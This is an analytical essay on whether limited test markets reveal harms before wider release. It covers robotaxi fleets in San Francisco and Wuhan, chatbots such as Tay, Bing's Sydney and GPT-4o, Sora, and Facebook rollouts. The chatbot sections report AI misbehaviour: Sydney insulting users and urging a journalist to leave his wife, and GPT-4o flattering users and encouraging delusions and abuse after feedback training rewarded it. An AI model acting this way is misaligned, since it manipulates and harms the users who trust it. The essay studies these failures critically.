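Someone would have had to think of testing this, but the risk was known. Smith points out that a federal advisory committee recommended "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024. He and fellow academic Matt Wansley had also called for plans that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and driverless cars blocking the road.

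Waymo's corrections address both the number of requests and the speed of the response. It now gets an internal alert when requests about dark traffic lights spike, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, went further at the March hearing, saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

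In the example, cutting each car's requests from six an hour to two would let the same twenty staff keep 1,200 cars moving. Waymo's San Francisco fleet had already passed that size by September 2026, so a partial cut would not have helped for long. Removing the requests solves the problem for dark traffic lights, but an earthquake would also bring rubble, closed roads and fires, and hundreds of cars could again need help at once. This is why SFMTA wants companies to update and rehearse their emergency plans as their fleets grow.

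### The Wuhan stoppage

Three months after the blackout, a robotaxi failure in China had much more to do with the robotaxi system itself. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive reports of driverless cars blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. A traffic officer said the failure had affected at least 100 of them, The Express Tribune (2026) reported.

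Some of the cars stopped on elevated ring roads, and videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended several of them. Police reported no injuries. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. Lu could open the doors but stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. Customer service didn't answer, and after about half an hour an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue".

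The only official explanation so far is the police's early reference to a "system failure". On 2 April, a city transport official promised to publish an investigation's findings. In July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) found that Baidu still hadn't, although residents had been able to hail cars again in some outer districts since August. In late November, Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) gave no cause either, but cited local officials who said Apollo Go was running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return.

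The most common theory is that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's servers and stopped where they were as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the connection was probably at fault, not the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected either a communication fault or a software flaw, and suggested that the designers of the "safe stop" may not have considered how it would affect traffic if many cars used it at the same time. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents the lost connection as fact but offers no evidence.

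Two details make the theory plausible. Customer service also told a second passenger, quoted by FintecDaily, that the network was at fault. Lu's car left the main carriageway after its emergency button got a response, so at least one of the stopped cars could still drive.

### Would one car alone have stopped?

Asking what a single car would have done in the same situation can help separate density-dependent failures from faults in a shared system. In the San Francisco blackout, the same staff would have answered a lone Waymo car promptly, and it would have driven on. In Wuhan, if the theory of a lost connection is right, a lone Apollo Go car would have stopped in the road as the hundred did.

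A fault like the one in Wuhan can therefore show up in a fleet of any size, and a company can test for it with one car. Engineers can disconnect the car from the network on a closed road and see whether it pulls over or stops in its lane. A Chinese draft standard completed in June 2026 would require driverless cars to handle such a failure with their own systems, according to iFeng.

The number of cars still affects how much damage the fault does. If ten recovery crews each need 20 minutes per car, they can clear ten stopped cars in 20 minutes, but they need three hours and 20 minutes to clear a hundred. Stopped cars also block the roads the crews need.

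But the theory could be wrong, which is why the missing explanation matters. Wuhan had more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars by late 2024, according to Caixin Global's summary. If the servers failed because too many cars were using them, a single car would have been fine, and a smaller fleet elsewhere could run for years on the same system without trouble. Apollo Go had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026. Officials in those cities can't tell from the public record whether their fleets already have the fault, will develop it as they grow, or were never at risk.

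A smaller group of cars had stalled in San Francisco on the night of 11 August 2023, when about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach district and blocked traffic. Cruise said crowds at a music festival across the city had overloaded the mobile network that the cars needed to reach remote staff. Since the overload came from other people's phones, even a single car could have lost its connection, but traffic jammed because about ten cars stopped in the same few streets.

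Applied to all four incidents, the question gives these answers:

| Incident | One car alone | Effect of more cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise stalls, 2023 | Stops | Together they block a street |
| Honking depot, 2024 | Stays quiet | More cars honk at each other |
| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Gets an answer and drives on | Each car waits longer |
| Wuhan stoppage, 2026 | Probably stops | More blocked roads, slower rescue |

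### Cars that react to each other

Of the four failures, the honking depot is the purest example of one that depends on density, and the least harmful. In the summer of 2024, Waymo cars in a San Francisco car park kept waking the neighbours by honking at each other, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo had recently taught its cars to honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. This worked well on the streets, where the other vehicle was usually someone else's, but in the car park nearly all the vehicles were Waymos, reversing around each other as they came and went. Waymo said it hadn't expected the feature to go off so often in its own car parks, and it changed the software.

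The number of pairs of cars that can honk at each other grows from one with two cars to 780 with 40. Waymos were far more densely packed in the car park than on any public street, so Waymo had in effect accidentally tested how its cars behave when surrounded by each other. A company could do this deliberately by filling a car park with its own cars and having them merge, give way and reverse around each other before it adds more cars to a city.

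Robotaxis have also reacted to each other on the road, with more serious results. Wang's report on the San Francisco hearing links to a video of three Waymo cars blocking a residential street. Two of them seem to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped when it detected them. Smith suggests that such jams may be hard to clear if the company's system treats each car independently, because someone has to work out which car to move first.

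A launch can also reveal milder effects long before a serious failure. In 2024, when robotaxis were still a small fraction of Wuhan's taxis, Fortune (2024) reported that people there were complaining that Apollo Go's cars caused traffic jams, partly by driving too cautiously, and had nicknamed them "silly radishes". While one slow car is a nuisance only to the few drivers behind it, several on the same road can leave nowhere to overtake. Complaints about slow cars are therefore worth tracking against the number of robotaxis on each road as the fleet grows.

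## Have test markets caught chatbot failures in time?

If a robotaxi blocks a bus, its logs record that it stopped. Chatbot companies also log conversations, but a person or program must still recognise an abusive or false reply as a failure. In the clearest case so far, people in India used Microsoft's own support forum to describe a serious fault in one of its chatbots, eleven weeks before the company's worldwide launch of a chatbot with much the same fault.

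### XiaoIce and Tay

In 2014, Microsoft released XiaoIce in China as a chatbot for friendly conversation. Millions of young people were soon messaging it every day. They turned to it after a break-up or after losing a job, and often told it "I love you", according to a New York Times report quoted by Santa Clara University.

Microsoft then released Tay, a similar chatbot for young Americans, on Twitter in March 2016. Tay quickly began using a racial slur and calling feminism a "cancer", according to Matsakis (2023) in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*. Microsoft took it offline in less than 24 hours.

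Peter Lee, who led the company's research division, explained the failure in a blog post that week. XiaoIce's success had made Microsoft wonder whether such a chatbot would be as popular in a very different culture, and Tay was its first attempt to find out. Before the launch, the company had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay. A group of people then organised an attack on a weakness that Microsoft had missed through what Lee called a "critical oversight".

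China failed as a test market for Tay because XiaoIce seems not to have faced a comparable attack there. Its nearly two years of friendly conversation were good evidence that people would enjoy such a chatbot, but weak evidence about what would happen when people tried to corrupt it. The two launches differed in language, platform, law and users, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Some press coverage called XiaoIce the "nicer" chatbot, but the difference may have been in how users treated it.

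Launching on Twitter probably made Tay's failure worse. Anyone could see Tay's replies, so a person who got it to write something vile had an audience, and others could copy the trick within minutes. Microsoft had designed Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24, but anyone with a Twitter account could write to it, so the launch wasn't limited to the US in practice.

### The complaint about "Sidney"

On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called "Sidney" was misbehaving. It had called her "irrelevant and doomed" and told her she was wasting her time. *20th February 2023* (Willison, 2023) quotes another reply, "I do not need or want your feedback." The chatbot also kept returning to an imaginary battle between its creator and "Sophia". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they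 closely resemble what users elsewhere saw three months later.

At least one other person in the thread said the bot should be "removed or fixed completely". The customer service worker who answered did not seem to know the test existed, and asked whether the post was about Bing, Microsoft's search engine.

Microsoft was testing a chat feature in Bing under the code name Sydney, and it launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Within days, people were posting hostile and bizarre replies from it. In the best-known conversation, the chatbot told the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data company Nomic, drew attention to the Indian thread only after this. Digital Trends reported that Schmidt passed it to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who publicised it.

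Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, was surprised by the failures. He wrote that Sydney had run in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later conceded that the team had missed some cases. The team had focused on accuracy, security and the kinds of harmful content that Microsoft's responsible-AI rules covered, and a chatbot that insults a user during a long argument does not fit any of these categories very well.

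The fault was harder to see because it appeared in long conversations, and most people stopped after one to three turns. Parakhin explained that in a long exchange the chatbot could lose track of who had said what. If the user had been arguing, the chatbot would continue the argument.

This kind of fault nearly disappears in an average rating. Suppose that 2 per cent of conversations run long and a tenth of those turn hostile. If users rate a hostile conversation 1 out of 5 and every other conversation 4.5, the average for the whole test falls only from 4.5 to 4.493. The average for long conversations alone falls to 4.15, so a company that sorts its ratings by conversation length would see the problem.

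Microsoft executives drew a different lesson. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, as saying that such problems were "impossible to discover in the lab", and Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing, as saying that a company has to get a product out and "test it with people". They were right that lab tests have limits. Microsoft had built a simulator in which a language model played a hostile user in thousands of conversations with Bing, and Parakhin found the simulated user less creative than real people and too polite by default. But Microsoft had already tested the chatbot with people in India, and at least two of them had reported the fault.

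Matsakis mostly excuses executives for not reading the forum posts, but she argues that, after Tay, Microsoft should have expected a chatbot to go wrong when users provoked it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said before the scandal that researchers, policy experts and engineers had worked together to study potential harms and build ways of measuring them. That work did not catch this failure, though it may well have prevented others.

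Microsoft's first remedy was to limit conversations with Bing to five turns, which it had done by the time the Indian thread became widely known, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Parakhin admitted that this was the fastest fix rather than the best one. If in December someone had connected the Indian complaints with long conversations, Microsoft could have launched with the limit in place and relaxed it gradually.

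### Which model did people in India use?

The value of the Indian warning depends partly on whether Microsoft tested the product it later released. Microsoft told Matsakis that it had begun testing "a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020" and had used what it learned in the new Bing. Futurism's *Beta Busted* cites a statement that testing began "more than a year ago", which is compatible but much vaguer. *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search* dates the start of testing to late 2021.

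These statements cover a test that lasted a year or more, during which the model changed. Parakhin described "gradual iterations" from a language model Microsoft had helped to build to the best one OpenAI had produced. Parakhin gave no date for the switch, so it is unclear from this description which model produced the November 2022 replies.

In March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the public preview of the new Bing had been running on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Jordi Ribas, who led Bing's engineering, said that OpenAI had shared its new model with Microsoft in summer 2022, months before the complaint. Microsoft could therefore have used GPT-4 in the Indian test, but having access doesn't show that it did.

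In a June 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft began testing Bing in India without approval from the deployment safety board, a joint body that was supposed to review new models for major risks. Some OpenAI employees believed that the Indian version contained the unreleased GPT-4. According to Kokotajlo's account, the board learned of the test through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, then did nothing to stop the wider release.

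Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this. He said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. Microsoft has said that the joint board's review process dates from 2021, and it lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. Neither statement shows whether a review took place before the Indian tests.

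Later reports support Kokotajlo's account. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell the company's board. In 2026, Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reported that Microsoft had reversed its denial and confirmed the use of GPT-4. The article doesn't quote the confirmation, so it's unclear whether Microsoft meant the whole test or only its last weeks, and whether the confirmation covered the conversations on the forum.

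The two possibilities imply different failures. If the complaints were about GPT-4 and reached the safety board, as Kokotajlo says, then the test market brought the harm to the attention of people with some authority, but Microsoft released the product anyway. If the complaints were about an older model, Microsoft had more reason to think they were out of date. They would still have deserved attention, because two different models that produce the same unusual abuse probably share a cause, perhaps in the instructions or example conversations that Microsoft gave them.

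Separately from the India test, OpenAI urged Microsoft in early 2023 not to rush the model into Bing without more training, because inaccurate and bizarre answers would take time to reduce, according to a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Business Standard (2023). Microsoft's employees had worried in autumn 2022, when they learned that OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT, that it would overshadow the new Bing. Given that competitive pressure, a clearer result from India might not have delayed the launch, though it might have persuaded Microsoft to start with shorter conversations.

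### Google's volunteers and the rest of America

Google tested its AI search summaries on a much larger scale. It first offered them in May 2023 to people who signed up for its Search Labs programme, according to MarTech's *Google rolls out AI Overviews for more complex searches*. A year later, it began giving them to everyone in the United States as AI Overviews. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said at the launch that people had already used the summaries "billions of times" and that hundreds of millions would have access that week, according to Pixel Envy's *Google Is Expanding A.I. Feature Availability in Search*.

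Within days, people were sharing screenshots of absurd advice, such as adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, or eating a small rock every day. Reid responded at the end of May in a post-mortem, Google's *AI Overviews*. Before the launch, the company had tested the feature on typical searches and a share of live search traffic, and had asked staff to attack it. Google says it has also had people rate the results and compare them side by side. Reid wrote that there was still "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature with many novel searches".

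The test was probably large enough to cover almost everything that people search for in earnest. The volunteers had made billions of searches, and a type of search that makes up only one in ten million would have appeared about a hundred times in every billion.

The launch changed why people searched. According to the post-mortem, almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. So few pages discuss the question seriously that the system found a joke article and treated it as advice. The glue advice came from a sarcastic comment on a discussion forum. Google also saw nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, along with many faked screenshots. People who join an experimental programme want to see what a feature can do and have little reason to try to make it look bad. Once the feature appeared at the top of everyone's results, people could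 get attention by finding a ridiculous answer.

The product had also changed. 9to5Google (2024) noted that the early experiment produced a summary for almost any search, while by launch week many simple searches no longer triggered one. Showing fewer summaries would normally reduce errors. It also means that the billions of earlier uses included many kinds of search that the released version didn't summarize, so their total overstates how much testing the released version had.

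After the launch, Google limited the use of jokes and forum posts as sources, improved its detection of nonsensical questions, and stopped showing summaries for some searches where they had been unhelpful. It reported finding a breach of its content policies in fewer than one in seven million different searches that produced a summary. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, not all errors, because a summary can be wrong without breaching a policy.

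The volunteer programme failed to reveal these errors before Americans saw them, but the American launch exposed them before most users elsewhere had the feature. Google made its changes within weeks and began to offer the summaries in six more countries in August, three months after the launch. By May 2025, the feature had 1.5 billion monthly users across 200 countries, according to Engadget's *1.5 billion people see Google's AI Overviews each month*, so most of these people got the feature after the fixes. However, the American test market had hundreds of millions of people in it, so it did little to contain the harm.

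### An update that users liked

More users would not have helped in every case. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the chatbot began to flatter people and agree with almost anything. Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* describes the chatbot egging on users who seemed to be having psychotic episodes and encouraging someone to emotionally abuse a partner. OpenAI started to withdraw the update within four days.

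OpenAI tried this update on a small share of its users rather than in one region, but it published a candid account of how the fault got through. It had trained the model partly on whether users clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. People often like flattery, so this rewarded the model for flattering them and weakened other training that had kept the tendency in check. The users who tried the update seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers felt that the model's tone was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that specifically measured flattery. It released the update because it had scored well, and later called this the wrong decision.

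The harm therefore occurred during the test, but OpenAI measured it as a benefit. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60 per cent of the old model's rated replies and 62 per cent of the flattering model's. With a thousand ratings for each model, the gap is slightly smaller than its standard error, so the result is inconclusive. With 100,000 ratings each, the gap is about nine standard errors, and the company can be practically certain that users prefer the flattering model. A bigger test, such as giving the update to everyone in New Zealand, would have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake.

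A longer test could have helped more than one with more users. OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. Someone may enjoy praise for a bad business plan and regret it after spending their savings. The doubts of the staff OpenAI overrode were also useful evidence, because those staff were judging whether the replies were good for the user, which a thumbs-up doesn't measure.

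### Group chats after a week

In November 2025, OpenAI piloted group chats in four countries and, based on positive early feedback, announced their worldwide release only a week later. The GPT-4o episode six months earlier had shown that such feedback can prove little.

In that week, OpenAI could see whether invitations worked, whether the chatbot interrupted people too often, and whether it revealed one member's private history to the others. Such a leak could occur in the first group's first hour, so OpenAI wouldn't need to launch in four countries to find it.

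Group behaviour develops more slowly and varies more. The pilot included only one weekend, and the decision to expand must have come before the announcement, so OpenAI had less than seven days of evidence. The first groups were probably small ones that enthusiasts set up with friends. Groups more likely to fall out, such as a school class or a divided family, tend to form later, after most members have heard of the feature.

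OpenAI allowed up to 20 people in a group. A group of four contains six pairs of people who might quarrel, while a group of 20 contains 190. If trouble rises with the number of pairs, one group of 20 carries as much risk as about 32 groups of four, so an early sample of mostly small groups would greatly understate the problem.

Feedback from a group can also hide bullying. If four members enjoy asking the chatbot to write jokes about the fifth, four out of five may rate the feature highly. To detect this, a company would have to look at who leaves a group and why, or ask members separately. It might also count the groups in which any member is unhappy, rather than only averaging ratings across all users.

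None of this shows that group chats caused harm. Perhaps nothing went wrong in the four countries because the feature is safe.

### The Sora app

On 30 September 2025, six weeks before the group-chat pilot, OpenAI released its Sora video app in the United States and Canada. Users needed an invitation and an iPhone. They could type a description to get a short, realistic video with sound, and could let other people put their face and voice in videos. The app reached a million downloads in less than five days despite the invitation requirement.

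People misused the app almost immediately, making videos of famous cartoon characters and of dead celebrities, whose consent the app did not require. Some showed Martin Luther King Jr. in degrading scenes. Others imitated living actors, including Bryan Cranston, who had not agreed to it. OpenAI marked each video with a visible moving watermark, but tools for removing it were online within about a week.

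OpenAI reacted fairly quickly. It had initially left it to the owners of fictional characters to object to their use, but on 3 October Altman promised to give them more control. In mid-October, OpenAI blocked videos of King at his family's request and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask for the same. A few days later, it announced stronger protection for living performers in a joint statement with Cranston and the actors' union.

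These changes came before the app reached Android phones in seven countries in early November, so people in the newer markets got a somewhat safer product. Sora's release went better than Bing's in this respect, because OpenAI recognised the problems and acted on them before expanding. But OpenAI could have found most of the problems without a test market, by having a few employees request videos of King or a cartoon character before the launch. The launch added pressure from the families, actors and studios who objected.

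The limits on access also gave little protection to the people in the videos. A video can harm them wherever they live, and a single user can make one that millions watch. In October, about two weeks after a launch confined to North America, Japan's government asked OpenAI not to infringe the copyright of anime and manga.

The later safeguards had only a short record to judge them by. In March 2026, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close the app, reportedly to free computing power for other products.

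### Why borders contain chatbots poorly

A robotaxi in San Antonio can only hit people there, but text and video cross borders as soon as someone posts them. A country-limited launch still contains harm quite well when the person most at risk is the user, such as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a delusion. It gives much weaker protection to people whom users deceive, imitate or defame, since they could be anywhere.

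Tricks for misusing a chatbot travel just as easily, and so does interest in finding them. Suppose that one user in 100,000 makes a serious effort to break a product, and that each of them has a 1 per cent chance of finding a certain fault:

| Situation | Users | People trying to break it | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet test market | 100,000 | 1 | 1% |
| Same market after a viral screenshot | 100,000 | 100 | 63% |
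| Worldwide release | 100 million | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

The chances in the table apply only if people work separately. In practice they post half-finished tricks for others to improve, so the chances after a viral screenshot are probably higher. The first two rows have the same number of users, which is why a company can't judge its protection against misuse from user numbers alone. It also needs some idea of how many people were trying to break the product and how skilled they were.

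Publicity also makes real failures harder to identify. Google had to tell real AI Overviews from fake ones while millions of people were seeing both. A company can check its own logs, but journalists and regulators usually can't, so they may dismiss a real failure or spread a false one.

Web search is another way for a chatbot's behaviour in one country to affect users in others. In February 2023, a writer who had posted about Sydney's behaviour reported that Bing was retrieving the posts and using them when people asked the chatbot about itself. Reports of strange behaviour could then shape its replies to users who had never seen that behaviour. A test in one country can't fully reproduce this effect, because most of the coverage that causes it appears after a wider launch.

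A company can partly address this by recruiting attackers for the test market. It could announce the test, pay outsiders for each new way of making the chatbot fail, and give them several weeks before the wider release. Some tricks would leak, but the company would learn about them while fewer people had the product. Announcing the test would also help people find failures that nobody was trying to cause. If journalists had known that Microsoft was testing a chatbot in India, one might well have found the forum thread before February.

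## What have place-by-place launches of other apps revealed?

In October 2017, Facebook changed the news feed for everyone in six countries. Publishers there spotted the damage within days, and Facebook abandoned the change less than five months after making it. For most other apps that spread place by place, the evidence took years and came from outside researchers, who compared places that had the app with places that did not yet have it.

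### The Explore Feed test

Facebook's news feed normally mixed posts from friends with posts from the pages of news outlets, charities, political parties and businesses. On 19 October 2017, Facebook began to separate the two in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka, according to Global Voices. The main feed then held only friends' posts and advertisements. Everything else moved to a second feed called Explore, which people had to press a button to see. A page could get back into the main feed by paying for an advertisement.

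Publishers soon reported heavy losses. Most of these figures come from Nieman Lab's *When a Facebook test moves news stories to a separate feed* (2017), and the Slovak one from Terenzani (2017), in *Slovak publishers now know better than to panic about Facebook Explore*:

| Publisher | Country | What fell | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several major news sites | Slovakia | People reached without paying | Two thirds |
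| Soy 502 | Guatemala | Traffic | 66% |
| Nómada | Guatemala | Traffic | 57% |
| Khmerload | Cambodia | People reached without paying | Half |
| Plaza Pública | Guatemala | Visits from Facebook | 48% |

These are the publishers' own comparisons over a few days, and not all the figures are consistent. Nómada normally got just under half of its traffic from Facebook, so the test alone couldn't have reduced its total traffic by 57 per cent. That figure may cover only visits from Facebook.

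Figures from Slovakia over a longer period show a milder effect. Terenzani reported that the biggest outlets' total audiences had held up two weeks into the test. Pixel Envy's *On the Receiving End of Being De-Prioritized in Facebook’s News Feed* reports that the newspaper Denník N had 3 per cent fewer readers in November than a year earlier and nearly 6 per cent fewer in December. Facebook's share of those readers fell from around 40 per cent to under 30. These figures imply that the paper's readership from Facebook fell by about 30 per cent, while its readership from other sources rose by about 10 per cent. Some smaller sites did not make up their losses in this way, and their traffic fell by tens of percentage points.

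Filip Struhárik, Denník N's social media editor, warned about the test in English on 21 October, two days after it began. Facebook published its explanation on 23 October. The company knew publishers would lose readers, because it had warned Soy 502 to expect a drop. Soy 502 was still unprepared for the size of the loss. Khmerload learned from press reports that the test included Cambodia.

Ordinary users were unlikely to warn Facebook that news had disappeared from their main feed. When Khmerload surveyed its readers, most seemed unaware that its posts were gone. Facebook was looking at whether people shared and commented more and whether they preferred the new arrangement, but neither measure shows whether people still saw the news. The publishers noticed because they tracked their own traffic.

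Publishers could also see the effect because the test covered whole countries. If Facebook had split the feed for a random 1 per cent of Slovaks, a two-thirds fall among them would have cut a publisher's total reach by about 0.7 per cent, too little to notice from one day to the next. Only Facebook could have found the fall, by checking its own logs. Khmerload's chief executive, In Vichet, suggested testing on only part of a country's population, which would have spared his site most of the loss but also hidden the problem from him.

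The reports of false stories are harder to check, because only Facebook could count how often people saw the stories and their corrections. The New York Times reported that Facebook's changes had amplified fabricated and sensational stories in countries such as Bolivia, according to the Benton Institute's *In Some Countries, Facebook’s Fiddling Has Magnified Fake News*. This is plausible because a false story shared by a friend stayed in the main feed, while a newspaper's correction moved to Explore.

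Facebook ended the test on 1 March 2018. In *Ending the Explore Feed Test* (Mosseri, 2018), the head of its news feed wrote that surveyed people were less satisfied with the posts they saw, and that the split hadn't helped them connect with friends and family. He also acknowledged feedback that the test had made important information harder to reach and that Facebook had explained it badly. As a result, Facebook changed how it chooses where to run tests.

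This test came close to meeting all four conditions for a safety test, since the harm occurred, publishers measured it, and Facebook dropped the design before releasing it more widely. It is less clear that Facebook dropped it because of the harm to publishers. The first reason Mosseri gave was users' dissatisfaction, which would probably have been enough alone. If users had liked the split, Facebook might have gone ahead despite the publishers' losses.

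The six-country test led Facebook to drop one design, but the company went on reducing the place of news in its feed, which also affected publishers outside the test countries. Vanian (2018) pointed out in *Facebook Just Ended This Big News Feed Test* that in January 2018, while the test was still running, Facebook announced that its main feed would show fewer news articles and less marketing. Mosseri called this a better answer to the same requests from users. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), a study of 40 American news organisations, describes a further loss of visibility years later.

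### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The Explore Feed's effect was easy to see because it was large and began overnight. A smaller or slower harm can be hard to distinguish from other changes happening at the same time. To isolate a product's effect, researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a place that got the product with the change in a place that didn't.

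Suppose that an electric scooter app launches in one town and not in another, and that their hospitals count injuries each month:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town with the app | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Town without the app | 80 | 95 | +15 |

Injuries rose by 30 a month in the first town, but they also rose by 15 a month in the second, perhaps because the weather improved. The method is to subtract the second increase from the first and attribute the remaining 15 injuries a month to the app.

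This is right only if injuries in the first town would also have risen by 15 without the app. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can't test it directly, but they can check whether injuries in the two towns followed similar trends before the launch.

The assumption is more doubtful when the places start at very different levels. Injuries in the second town rose by 19 per cent. If injuries in the first town would have risen by the same percentage without the app, they would have reached about 119, and the estimated effect falls from 15 injuries to 11. The table doesn't show which calculation is correct.

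When a company launches in many places on different dates, each place can serve as a comparison until the product arrives there. Researchers call this a staggered design. It is much more convincing than comparing a single pair of towns, because an unrelated event would have to occur in place after place, around the time of each launch, to produce the same pattern.

### Facebook and students' mental health

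Facebook's early rollout suits this method well. It opened at Harvard in February 2004, reached other colleges over the next two and a half years, and admitted only people with an email address from a participating college. By September 2005, about 85 per cent of students at colleges with access had a profile, so each college was close to a test of what happens when everyone there uses the app.

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 answers to a national student health survey. They recovered most of the dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list its newest colleges. The survey ran twice a year from 2000 to 2008 with the same questions, which covered symptoms such as hopelessness, exhaustion and anxiety, and treatment for depression.

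Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.02 to 0.15. The researchers put this at roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They estimate that it would raise the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 per cent, based on their conversion of the index to a standard depression scale. The effect seemed to grow with time on the site. It was stronger among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those living off campus.

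The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined but whose friends did. Experiments that pay individual people to give up a social network can't measure the effect of other people's use, because everyone around them stays on it. However, one such experiment found an effect on depression of 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.07 that Braghieri and colleagues found for severe depression. They think this suggests that most of the harm may have come from a student's own use. If so, the harm depended little on how many other students used Facebook, and a small random sample could have revealed it.

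Dean Eckles, a researcher who once worked for Facebook, raised a serious objection in *thefacebook and mental health trends* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, 2023). To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's organisers had revealed only the semester in which each college got Facebook, which left four groups to compare. The first consisted of elite universities and the last included many community colleges. Before Facebook existed, students in the first group had worse mental health than those in the last, by about as much as the effect the study later found. Dropping either group makes the result statistically insignificant. Without the first, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059, with a standard error of 0.040.

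The authors replied that the effect may really be larger in the first group, whose students had Facebook the longest. They had also compared students at the same college exposed for different lengths of time, which avoids comparing Harvard with a community college. The drop to 0.059 is well within the margin of error, so the objection weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it. It is reasonable to believe that Facebook did some harm to students' mental health, but the amount is quite uncertain.

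The study appeared in November 2022, more than 18 years after Facebook launched at Harvard and 16 years after it opened to the general public. The survey answers all date from 2008 or earlier, so waiting for the harm to develop accounts for little of that delay.

Facebook's usage figures would not have revealed the harm. In early 2006, close to three quarters of its users logged in at least once a day. To detect the harm, the company would have needed to survey a great many students about their health. A survey analysed with difference-in-differences needs about 15,000 students in each of four groups (with and without Facebook, before and after its arrival) for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 27 per cent, and more if students at the same college tend to resemble each other. That is expensive for a start-up, but a large company could easily afford it.

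### Ride-hailing and traffic in San Francisco

The ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft said they would reduce congestion. By 2016, they accounted for 15 per cent of vehicle trips within San Francisco. In *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*, Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) tested that claim in the city.

The researchers collected the positions of available cars from the two apps every five seconds for six weeks. When a car disappeared from an app, it had probably picked up a passenger, and when it reappeared, it had dropped the passenger off. The researchers also had records of traffic speeds from 2010, when there was hardly any ride-hailing, and from 2016.

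The researchers had no matching city without ride-hailing to compare with San Francisco, so they used a model to estimate what the city's traffic would have been in 2016 without it. They took the city's traffic model, which had been set up to match 2010, and ran it with the population, jobs and roads of 2016. They then checked whether traffic had slowed more than the model predicted on the streets and at the times of day with the most ride-hailing.

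| Scenario | Hours of delay per weekday | Change from 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 64,900 | |
| 2016, estimated without ride-hailing | 79,400 | +22% |
| 2016, with ride-hailing | 105,400 | +62% |

Ride-hailing added only about 5 per cent to total distance driven in the city but 33 per cent to traffic delay. The delay came from overload, so a test with a few hundred cars would have shown very little of it. On average, three ride-hailing cars replaced only about one other vehicle, and each stop for a passenger on a major street disrupted the kerb lane for nearly two and a half minutes.

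Uber's representatives suggested that deliveries and tourism might be responsible instead. Tourism seems too small to explain the pattern, since the researchers estimated that extra visitors would add at most 1 per cent to trips within the city. They had no data to rule out a change in deliveries, but delivery vans would have had to increase on the same streets and at the same hours as ride-hailing cars to produce the same pattern.

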